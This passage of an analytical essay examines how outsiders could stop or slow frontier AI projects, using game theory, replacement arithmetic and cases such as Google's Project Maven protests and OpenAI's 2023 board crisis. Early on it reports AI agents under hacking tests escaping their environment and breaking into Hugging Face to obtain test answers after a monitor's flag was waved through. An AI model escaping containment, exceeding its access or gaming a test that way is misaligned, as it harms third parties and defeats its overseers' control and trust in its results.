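# Stopping a frontier AI project from outside: persuasion, public pressure and force, and how each can fail

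## What stopping an AI project would require

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems that exist at a given time, and a frontier AI project is an effort to match or surpass them. A handful of companies and laboratories do this work, according to *Leading AI companies*, the research group Epoch AI's databases on their staff, funding and chips. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Superintelligence would go beyond today's systems and be far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some of the people working toward it think it could end in disaster. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend), put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he added that Anthropic had no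 plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

Someone who takes that warning seriously but works at none of these companies is an outsider, meaning a person or body without formal authority over the project. Outsiders include citizens, campaign groups and rival companies, as well as courts and states, which have power over a company but do not run it. An outsider may try to stop a project (end it), pause it (halt it for a time) or pace it (slow it deliberately). *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes AI forecasts and policy proposals, defines pacing more exactly as controlling when AI above a specified capability level gets built within a given jurisdiction.

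The problem of stopping an AI project from outside used to be mostly theoretical. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents whose hacking skills it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), drawing on the company's technical report, recounted that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June and that the staff on call had decided the test could continue. Anthropic and Meta then said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

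Nobody at Hugging Face had a say in whether that test went on, and no federal agency had to approve it. As of early September, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the companies had no required outside oversight and decided for themselves when to report worrying behaviour. An expert quoted in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026) said that what happens inside the companies "now clearly affects everyone outside of them".

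### What a project depends on

A frontier AI project needs staff, money, compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI), legal permission and public tolerance. Other people control each of these to some degree, and every option open to an outsider works by getting those people to withhold one of these needs.

| What the project needs | Who can withhold it | What an outsider can try |
| --- | --- | --- |
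| Staff | Researchers and engineers | Persuading people to refuse certain work or to quit |
| Money | Investors, cloud companies, customers | Boycotts, pressure on investors, claims for damages |
| Compute | Chip makers, data-centre owners, local authorities, exporting states | Export controls, local campaigns against data centres, force |
| Legal permission | Legislatures, regulators, courts | Lawsuits, government orders, treaties |
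| Public tolerance | Voters, users, the press | Open letters, protests, public demonstrations of danger |

A frontier project may be vulnerable to losing its staff because so few people can do the work. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary from early 2025, a venture capitalist with more than a decade of investing in AI relayed one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. Standout researchers earned $5 million a year or more. *Researchers United?* also notes that staff have limited power, because executives control the budgets, and when people resign over a company's direction, others replace them, often with similar ideas. Those who leave also tend to keep building AI. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, partly over safety, and an outsider might now want to slow Anthropic too.

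Money is harder to cut off, if only because there is so much of it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, would spend $770 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. A subscriber boycott would be small compared with these sums, but investors could have a larger effect if they came to expect lawsuits or a ban. Most of the money buys compute, which is physical, expensive and slow to install. Compute is therefore the natural target of export controls and of the most drastic proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which states would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.

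An American AI company has legal permission to train a model unless somebody obtains a law or an order against it, whereas a drug company has to get permission before it sells a drug. Outsiders who want to stop the training therefore have to act. A loss of public tolerance doesn't stop a project directly, but it changes what the other four groups are willing to do.

### From hopeless to debatable

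For years, the people most afraid of superintelligence hardly considered slowing it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) described a community that would try to design a perfectly good "godlike" machine but thought it delusional to ask people not to build a bad one. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, collected the reasons she had heard. The blogger Scott Alexander gave three: slowing down would mostly hold back the United States and the more careful companies, so reckless ones would get there first; coordinating the whole world looked close to impossible; and campaigning against AI progress would betray friends inside the AI companies whose goodwill was useful. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, expected regulation to fail because voters and politicians like technology and the jobs it brings, and he thought that pushing for it would turn AI researchers against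 the safety community. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger, thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

Grace's first reply is that restraint is common. She listed technologies that she guessed were valuable but that people had slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, human cloning, genetically modified food and geoengineering. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Economic incentives can also be weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

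Grace's cases are evidence against the claim that slowing a valuable technology would be unheard of, but they are weaker evidence against Alexander's worry about rivals. She chose them because somebody had slowed the technology, so they cannot show how often such attempts succeed. In some of them, a regulator already had the power to block the technology. The vaccine case also shows that caution can lead to deaths.

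Grace argued that coordination need not mean a world treaty that every party wants to break. People coordinate on not eating sand because nobody gains from it, and on dress and manners through mild social punishment. If advanced AI really would kill its makers along with everyone else, spreading good information might achieve much of the coordination needed. She also didn't think people were hard to convince. The median machine-learning researcher in surveys already gave a 5–10% chance of AI destroying humanity, and she guessed that convincing the ten most relevant laboratory leaders would bring "a decent slow-down", though she said she had little evidence for this. To the objection that urging a slowdown would betray AI researchers, she replied that they have no right to endanger the world, and that plenty of people outside the safety community could urge it instead.

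Grace also denied that regulators need to understand AI to slow it. Badly aimed rules delay things every day, usually by accident, and public dislike held back genetic engineering without the public learning how it works. That seems right about delay in general, but a clumsy rule may still push work to places it does not reach, and she only tentatively expected the net effect to be slower progress.

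She replied to Yudkowsky that a year's delay is worth having. Safety research continues during that year, governments change, and opinion can shift very fast, as it did about the coronavirus in February 2020. People may also decide during that year to extend the delay by another. She leaned toward thinking that some near-term slowing was a good idea, and insisted mainly that people should think about it.

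In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to disclose more, and spreading power among more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The plan put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the AI Futures Project later suggested that it may be better to start with domestic regulation. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is also more hopeful about domestic rules than about international ones, though fairly pessimistic about both. The dispute has moved from whether anyone should try to slow AI development to how much delay a particular measure would produce, which depends on who is next behind the developer being restrained.

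### Replacement and the four-month example

Replacement occurs when rivals or new hires do the work that somebody stopped. How much of the stoppage's effect it undoes depends on the lead, the time by which one project is ahead of the next. Suppose that project A leads, project B is four months behind and moving at the same speed, and A vanishes overnight. The best system is now B's, which is about as good as A's was four months ago. B needs about four months to reach the point where A stopped, and every later milestone also arrives about four months late.

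The figure is realistic. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capability index. That is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* reports a longer lag of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

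All of these numbers measure past gaps. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the time since the leader was at the follower's current level differs from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The second quantity is the one that matters to an outsider, and it depends on how fast B moves once A is gone. If B moves at *s* times the old pace, it reaches A's last level after 4/*s* months, and *t* months after the closure the frontier is 4 − (*s* − 1)*t* months behind where it would have been.

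If B hires A's best people and speeds up by a quarter (*s* = 1.25), it reaches A's last level in 3.2 months. If it keeps up that pace, the delay is gone after 16 months. If B had been copying A and now has to work things out itself, at four-fifths of its old speed (*s* = 0.8), it needs five months to reach that level, and the delay keeps growing, reaching eight months after 20 months.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with about a tenth of the leaders' compute stay close behind them. They reproduce published or rumoured methods. For example, several laboratories built their own "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI releasing the first one, o1. They also hire people away from the leaders and train on text written by the leaders' models, which Epoch guesses, with low confidence, can reduce the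 compute needed severalfold. If the leader disappeared, followers would lose all three advantages, at least in part. But followers also do their own research. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they would probably not do if they could simply copy finished methods.

Epoch's main conclusion is that compute matters most in deciding who can compete at the frontier. If so, an outsider who closes a company should worry about its chips at least as much as about its researchers. A closure that frees A's data centres for B to rent could push *s* well above 1.

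The length of the delay also depends on how many projects stop together. If one company closes, its nearest competitor, perhaps weeks behind, takes the lead. A national law that halts every American project leaves only the foreign ones, which are further behind and have less compute. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together. The foreign projects would also lose the American models they learn from. A national stop would therefore probably gain more than four months, though Epoch thinks the outlook for Chinese compute beyond the next two or three years is very uncertain.

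### The race as a game

Replacement also affects the companies' own choices, since each can expect a rival to take the place it gives up. In a simple example, two companies, A and B, can each either pace or race. Each outcome has two scores, A's first, showing how good it is for each company.

| | B paces | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

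If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It explains the plea in Axios's headline on the staff warnings of September 2026, which described laboratories as "begging" for someone to slow the race. Each company would prefer that both pace rather than both race, but neither can bring that about by pacing alone.

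An outsider can change the result by changing the payoffs, and a penalty of more than 1 on racing is enough. With a penalty of 1.5, a company gets 2.5 by racing and 3 by pacing if the other paces, and −0.5 by racing and 0 by pacing if the other races. Each company therefore paces whatever the other does. The penalty has to be likely as well as large, and it has to apply to both companies. If a court or a protest movement can reach only A, then A paces and gets 0, while B races and gets 4.

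Restraint is also easier to sustain if the companies face the same choice repeatedly, because each can offer to pace for as long as the other does and to race permanently after a breach. Cheating then gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later round, so it brings no net gain as long as each round has at least a one-in-three chance of being followed by another. This works only if each company can see what the other is doing and expects later rounds. A company that expects superintelligence to settle the contest permanently expects no later losses to deter it from cheating.

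The remaining way is to change what the companies believe about winning. Grace argued that the prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong game. In her version, building AI costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. With no risk of catastrophe, both build. She then added a chance that building by either player destroys everything, costing each player 10. At a 50% chance, if the other player abstains, building is worth −1 on average and abstaining is worth 0, so a player should abstain too. If the other builds, building is worth −6 on average and abstaining −10, so a player should build.

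With Grace's numbers, a player does better to build if the chance of catastrophe is below 45% and to abstain if it is above 90%, whatever the other player does. Between those thresholds, each player does best by doing what the other does, and trust or communication could lead both to abstain. Grace stresses that she made the numbers up, and different numbers would move the thresholds. A player who counts extinction as far worse than losing, for example, would reach the middle range at a much lower probability.

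She built a fuller model in which companies divide their effort between safety and capability, and half of one company's safety work also benefits the other. In one of her examples, the chance of doom from unaligned AI is only 7% and the opponent puts all its effort into capability. The company's best choice is still to put all its effort into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a better chance of winning. Small changes in the assumptions reverse such results, and she claimed only that it is "pretty non-obvious" whether to speed up or slow down. Evidence of danger can therefore change a company's best move without outsiders imposing any penalty, provided the company believes it.

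### When one actor is enough

Penalties and treaties need many people to agree, but a single actor can carry out some drastic acts. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed the separate problem this creates in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When several well-meaning actors can each take a step alone, whoever has the highest opinion of the step decides whether it happens, and if it is harmful, that person has misjudged it most.

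Suppose ten people or groups are each considering a drastic act against an AI project. The act would do more harm than good, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it justified. If their judgements are independent, the chance that all ten refrain is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 40%. For *N* actors who each err with probability *p*, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At the same 5% error rate, it is 64% with 20 actors and 92% with 50. To bring the risk for a group of ten down to 5%, each member would have to err only about once in 200 times.

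The risk in this calculation comes from the number of people able to act, even though none of them is selfish or unusually foolish. But assuming that they err independently is a strong assumption. People who read the same essays tend to make the same mistakes, so the figure for ten actors would be below 40%, and only 5% if they all err together.

The same arithmetic applies when one actor can block something good. If a voluntary pause needs all ten leading companies, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the pause will again fail about 40% of the time. The problem also arises in AI development itself. If any of ten companies can release a dangerous system, whether one is released will tend to depend on the company that most underrates the danger.

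Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Actors can share their evidence before deciding. They can ask what it would mean if they were the only ones in favour, and raise their standard for acting accordingly. Or they can, in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought" by deferring to a law, an institution or a majority vote even when they disagree with it. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

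One objection to deferring to a vote of one's peers is that progress has often come from people who refused to defer. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that the vote could include the wider public, which might have sided with Ellsberg. The second reply weakens the rule of deferring, since almost anyone can imagine a public that agrees with them. The argument for deferring is strongest for acts that nobody can undo. It is weaker for an open letter, which does little harm if mistaken because readers can ignore it.

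### Five questions for every case

An attempt to stop a project can succeed on its own terms and leave the frontier where it was. Five questions help to tell a real stop from a project that somebody delayed, moved or took over:

1. **What was cut off?** The answer should name staff, money, compute, legal permission or public tolerance, and say how much of it the project lost.
2. **What stopped?** Ending one contract, withdrawing one model and halting all training are very different results.
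3. **For how long?** The relevant comparison is with the date on which the work would otherwise have been finished.
4. **Who replaced it?** A rival may have taken the contract, the customers, the researchers or the chips.
5. **What else changed?** New laws and new allies belong here, and so does backfire, when an intervention speeds up, hides or hardens the project that it was meant to stop.

The aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in is a small example of a pause in an AI project, though no outsider imposed it. OpenAI itself paused part of its model work, held back a model called Astra and tightened controls on its research systems at some loss of speed. GPT-6 Astra came out in the first days of September, within two months of the break-in, so a rival had little time to replace anything. The lasting change was legal. Alabama's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, and Axios reported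 that attorneys general in other states asked the company to preserve its internal documents.

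## Google employees against Project Maven, 2018, and the staff letter of 2026

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, begun in April 2017, that uses AI to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. The drones were recording far more video than military analysts could watch. In September 2017 Google won a contract to help and, according to The Intercept (2018), tried to conceal its part by working through another contractor, ECS Federal. Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the arrangement in March 2018, and many Google employees objected.

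Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and to adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018) reported that more than 3,100 employees, dozens of them senior engineers, had signed by early April. By June the number had passed 4,000. About a dozen people resigned, and more than 700 academics supported the staff in a letter of their own.

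Managers first played the contract down. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, defended it at a company meeting and told staff that it was worth "only" $9 million. Internal emails obtained by The Intercept (2018) put the expected revenue at $15 million at first and eventually $250 million a year. A spokesman said that most people had signed the protest letter before Google had a chance to explain the work, which the company described as "non-offensive" (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *'The business of war'*).

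On 1 June Greene gave way and told her staff, "There will be no follow-on to Maven," according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The staff had asked Google to cancel the contract, but the company kept working on Maven until the 18-month contract ran out in March 2019. Six days after Greene's announcement, Pichai published AI principles that still allowed military work outside a list of applications Google would not pursue. Data Center Dynamics quotes the list, which included weapons whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms.

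### Why Google gave way

Greene said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven now, because the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to Gizmodo's sources, quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) found that organisations often abandon AI systems for reasons that, like Greene's, have little to do with ethics. They list resistance from employees as one of dozens of factors, alongside expense, poor performance and legal risk.

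Google could drop Maven without losing much. It was a single contract that had brought in little money so far, and none of Google's main businesses depended on it. Keeping it was causing more trouble every week. Engadget's *Google's military AI drone program may be more lucrative than it said* (2018) recounts that before the news broke, Fei-Fei Li, a senior AI scientist in the cloud business, had worried in an email about the press reporting that Google was "secretly building AI weapons". Google also needed the people who were signing, and engineers of that kind could presumably find other jobs easily. The main demand was clear enough that managers knew what would end the revolt and staff could check whether they had done it.

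Greene's division was also bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, but Google dropped the bid later in 2018. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) credits the new principles with that withdrawal. Alex Turner was a research scientist who later left the company over another military deal. JEDI was a much larger contract than Maven, though Amazon and Microsoft dominated the government cloud business and Google might well have lost.

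### What became of the victory

The Pentagon kept much of what Google had built. Early in 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that another technology company would take over the Maven work and run some of it on ordinary Google Cloud servers. The Intercept (2019) reported that Google's own ethics reviewers had approved the new company. Kraus (2026), reviewing Katrina Manson's book on Maven in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, adds that the military went on using Google's algorithms after the contract ended. The military stopped using them only in early 2020, when Apple, for reasons unrelated to the staff's campaign, bought the company maintaining them and ended its Maven work.

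By then Maven no longer depended on those algorithms. In 2018 Palantir, a data-analysis company, had begun building a platform to display Maven's findings, and it became the programme's main industrial partner. Its contract ceiling for Maven passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. American forces used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered that the platform become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget.

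It is unclear whether the revolt slowed Maven. Kraus calls Google's exit a major setback, but he reports that Maven spread to more than 60 sites during 2018. One member of the Maven team blamed Google's resistance for a delay, and claimed that otherwise the ten Afghan civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would have lived. This is a guess by someone with a stake in the programme, but if he is right, the protest harmed some people as well as helping others.

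Google's weapons pledge lasted less than seven years. On 4 February 2025 the company published new principles without it. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that companies and governments with shared values should work together, as Fortune (2025) reported. Their post did not openly mention the deleted promises, according to a complaint letter from Senator Markey's office. The 2018 staff had won a policy statement that Google could rewrite at any time, and many of the conditions that had forced the company to make it were gone.

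Google had also made another revolt harder to organise. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, interviewed a namesake, Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven. She said that after the protest the company cracked down on internal communication, closing many staff mailing lists and its internal social network. Under the five questions, the crackdown counts as backfire. She also thought that layoffs had weakened the staff's bargaining position, and that companies now hoped AI might replace some engineers.

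### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. During the standoff, staff at Google and OpenAI published a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" and to keep refusing the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

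More than 200 people had signed the letter when Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) appeared on 27 February. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* soon counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google. About half gave their names. The organisers said they belonged to no AI company, political party or advocacy group, so the campaign came partly from outside the companies. The total later reached nearly 1,000, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. That is about a quarter of the Maven petition's total, which came from Google alone.

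The signatories described their employers as being in something close to a prisoner's dilemma. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this could work only while none of them knew where the others stood. The letter was meant to provide that knowledge, but it could show only where the staff stood, and executives made the decisions. It also didn't change the payoffs. The government was penalizing restraint, and everyone could see the consequences of Anthropic's refusal.

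OpenAI gave in first. On 27 February its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, and the same day OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the deal protected those lines, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. After staff protests, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation, Altman called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

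Google signed two months later, at 4 p.m. on 27 April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), as nearly 600 employees were urging Pichai to refuse. Their letter asked him to reject all classified work, and some 20 directors and vice presidents signed it openly, IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported. Google's contract states that its AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human control, but experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. A lawyer she consulted also thought Google would have to remove safeguards that blocked a lawful use. OpenAI's contract seemed stricter to him on both points, though OpenAI had published less of it.

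The 2018 protest may explain part of Google's two-month delay. In March 2026 the New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a contract under pressure from staff. Their doubts grew when several Google researchers signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner had recruited nearly half of the Google signatories and thinks he increased the hesitation. The newspaper's account is consistent with his view but relies on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon signed with Google anyway. By 1 May the Pentagon had similar agreements with eight companies, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

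### The chief scientist's leverage

Turner had expected petitions to fail. He judged that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might care a great deal about losing ten people, or even one, whom it could not easily replace. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, the company's family of AI models. Dean had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to intervene, and Turner wrote 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules that Dean could put to Pichai.

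Turner preferred one person to a group because a group is easy to break up. If several senior people threaten to leave together, the company can offer some of them large retention bonuses (he imagines $15 million), and once a few accept, the rest have less reason to leave. Relying on one person avoids this problem, but the outcome then depends entirely on that person's choice. Dean publicly broke with his employer's silence by signing the brief for Anthropic, but Turner does not think Dean ever threatened to resign over the Pentagon deal. He infers this mostly from the contract's lack of binding limits, which is weak evidence because Pichai could have heard such a threat and signed anyway.

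Dean left in August 2026, along with several other prominent researchers (Fortune, 2026). Nothing public connects his departure with the contract, and Google was still defending its military work in October. His departure came too late to test Turner's theory properly, because the threat of losing him could have moved Google only before it signed.

Others left explicitly in protest. René Mayrhofer, a director in charge of Android platform security, resigned in June, saying management had "lost its moral compass". In October Andreas Kirsch, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the BBC that Google's governance was too weak for military AI or for developing superintelligence safely (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer there, resigned the same month and spoke publicly despite a contract that she said barred her from ever criticising Google. Her challenge helped force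 the company to reverse its position on gagging former staff (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*), but the protests did not end the military contract.

### Dropping a customer or dropping the product

Google could still turn down a weapons project in 2026. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms. The Next Web noted the contrast with the deal Google signed in April. A company can decline to build a drone swarm because its use is obvious, but Gemini is a general-purpose model, and when Google sells access to it on a classified network, the company may never learn what the customer does with it.

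People who improve Gemini for one customer improve it for all of them, so they cannot withhold their labour from the military alone. This weakens the position of staff who object to a particular use. In 2018, by contrast, an engineer could refuse to work on Maven and carry on with something else at Google. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori came to regard the race to deploy general-purpose AI as itself harmful, even though her own work, on sending power through the electricity grid more efficiently, was peaceful.

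Staff who wanted to stop a frontier AI project would face a much harder task than the protesters of 2018 or 2026 did. The 2018 petitioners asked Google to give up one contract and stay out of the weapons business, and the 2026 signatories asked Google and OpenAI to refuse certain uses. Neither group asked its employer to stop building more capable AI. Google could give up Maven and keep its engineers, its other customers and its research, but a company that stopped developing frontier models would lose a product that its staff's jobs and its plans for growth depend on. The $250 million a year that Google once hoped to earn from Maven is tiny compared with what the largest data-centre owners now spend. Many of the staff whose refusal would matter most joined to build these models, and rivals would be eager to hire them.

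## Dissent, resignations and dismissals at OpenAI and Anthropic

The Google protesters asked their employer to give up a customer or a use of its technology. By 2022 some people who feared AI wanted outsiders to ask researchers for much more: to stop building frontier AI altogether. They compared this with Israel's efforts to delay an Iranian nuclear bomb, which include persuading nuclear scientists to defect. Israeli strategists keep trying even though Iran may eventually get the bomb, because they value every year without one. To them, a year without superintelligence seemed worth at least as much. Yet the people most pessimistic about making AI safe spent almost none of their time trying to dissuade the researchers they believed were about to kill everyone.

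One advocate tried persuasion on EleutherAI, a nonprofit collective that was building open language models. After about an hour of polite argument, some members admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing exciting results, however dangerous. The group shifted more toward alignment research soon afterwards, but it had already hinted that it would, and the advocate did not know whether the conversation had helped.

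### Objections to asking

A researcher accused of hastening the apocalypse will probably dismiss the next person who raises the subject, even if that person argues better. Most advocates accepted this and proposed treating researchers as future allies and helping them find other work. EleutherAI was also an easy audience because its members already shared the worry, unlike most researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind.

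A bigger difficulty is that the most careful people are the most likely to leave. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers take the danger seriously, and 100 of them resign. If one in ten of their replacements is worried, the company soon has 1,000 researchers again, but only 110 who take the danger seriously. Advocates replied that a worried researcher who spends the day making models more capable isn't restraining anybody. They added that the best researchers are scarce, so replacements may be less good or slow to arrive, and that some of those who heard the argument and stayed would push for more safety work.

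*Do you work at an AI lab?*, an online appeal, urged staff to resign immediately. One reader replied that a replacement would be almost as good at the work and care far less about extinction, and thought worried staff should wait until many of them could press for a pause together. The appeal's author then suggested a strike to demand that companies drop capability research in favour of alignment, and recommended forming a union. A strike would avoid leaving the work to less worried people, because strikers intend to come back, but many people have to join at the same time. The reader liked the idea of a union but feared it would put salaries ahead of preventing extinction.

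In 2025 other campaigners accepted that staff who thought the race reckless could keep their jobs, provided they said publicly that they would rather all the companies stopped. They argued that politicians who wonder whether scientists would support a ban cannot find out if the scientists keep quiet, and that somebody who joins a company to improve it from within may gradually adopt its outlook. Several employees of AI companies responded by publicly endorsing a ban or a slowdown. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind declined because a ban seemed politically out of reach and public statements seemed likely either to go unnoticed or to annoy the senior people whose decisions safety staff hope to influence. The campaigners' supporters answered that if a company fired people for honest opinions about the danger, the scandal would do more good than those people could have done by staying.

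### November 2023

By then, OpenAI's staff had already faced a choice between the company and the board responsible for restraining it. A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and its duty was to the company's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, not to investors. The board was part of OpenAI and had full authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of its six members did so on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no example. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his post as board chairman and resigned the same day.

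Over the weekend investors and managers pressed the directors to take Altman back. The talks failed, and late on Sunday the board appointed Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its compute, announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although as a director he had voted to remove Altman. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted to remove him, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats and only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

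The staff had money at stake, because the dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many of them also trusted Altman, and the directors had given them no evidence that they shouldn't. But Microsoft's offer probably mattered most, because it let employees threaten to leave without risking their careers.

The offer also left the directors with nothing to gain by holding out, because the same people would do the same work at Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could interfere. Even a director who cared only about safety, and was willing to see OpenAI collapse, had a reason to reinstate Altman. The directors never said that they wanted to slow OpenAI down, so the episode is an imperfect test of whether a board could. It does show that staff can use their power to withhold work, which had forced Google out of Maven, to protect a project from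 people trying to restrain it.

### Leaving and keeping quiet

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team, resigned in May. Their team was looking for ways to control a superintelligence, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that within weeks Altman was leading a new safety committee himself.

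Kokotajlo estimated that about half of the 30 or so OpenAI researchers working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks) had left by August. He told Fortune (2024) that he suspected many of them shared his belief that the company was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks.

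Departing staff had found it hard to criticise OpenAI publicly because its exit papers required them to promise never to do so. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to forfeit about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox published the terms in May 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about them, although his signature was on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. OpenAI said it had never used that power, and it released most former staff from the promise.

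In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked AI companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI answered that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and the new safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

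The treatment of Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests why staff might distrust a hotline. Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, had written a memo on OpenAI's weak defences against espionage. *OpenAI #8* relates his account that he got an official warning for sending it to the board after a serious security incident. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. The main official reason was that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers months before, but he said the company told him that the memo was why he was being fired instead of just warned. Before the dismissal, he said, interviewers asked him about the superalignment team's loyalty and his actions during the board crisis. If so, the failed attempt to remove Altman had backfired by making managers warier of their safety staff.

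### Jacob Coxon's resignation

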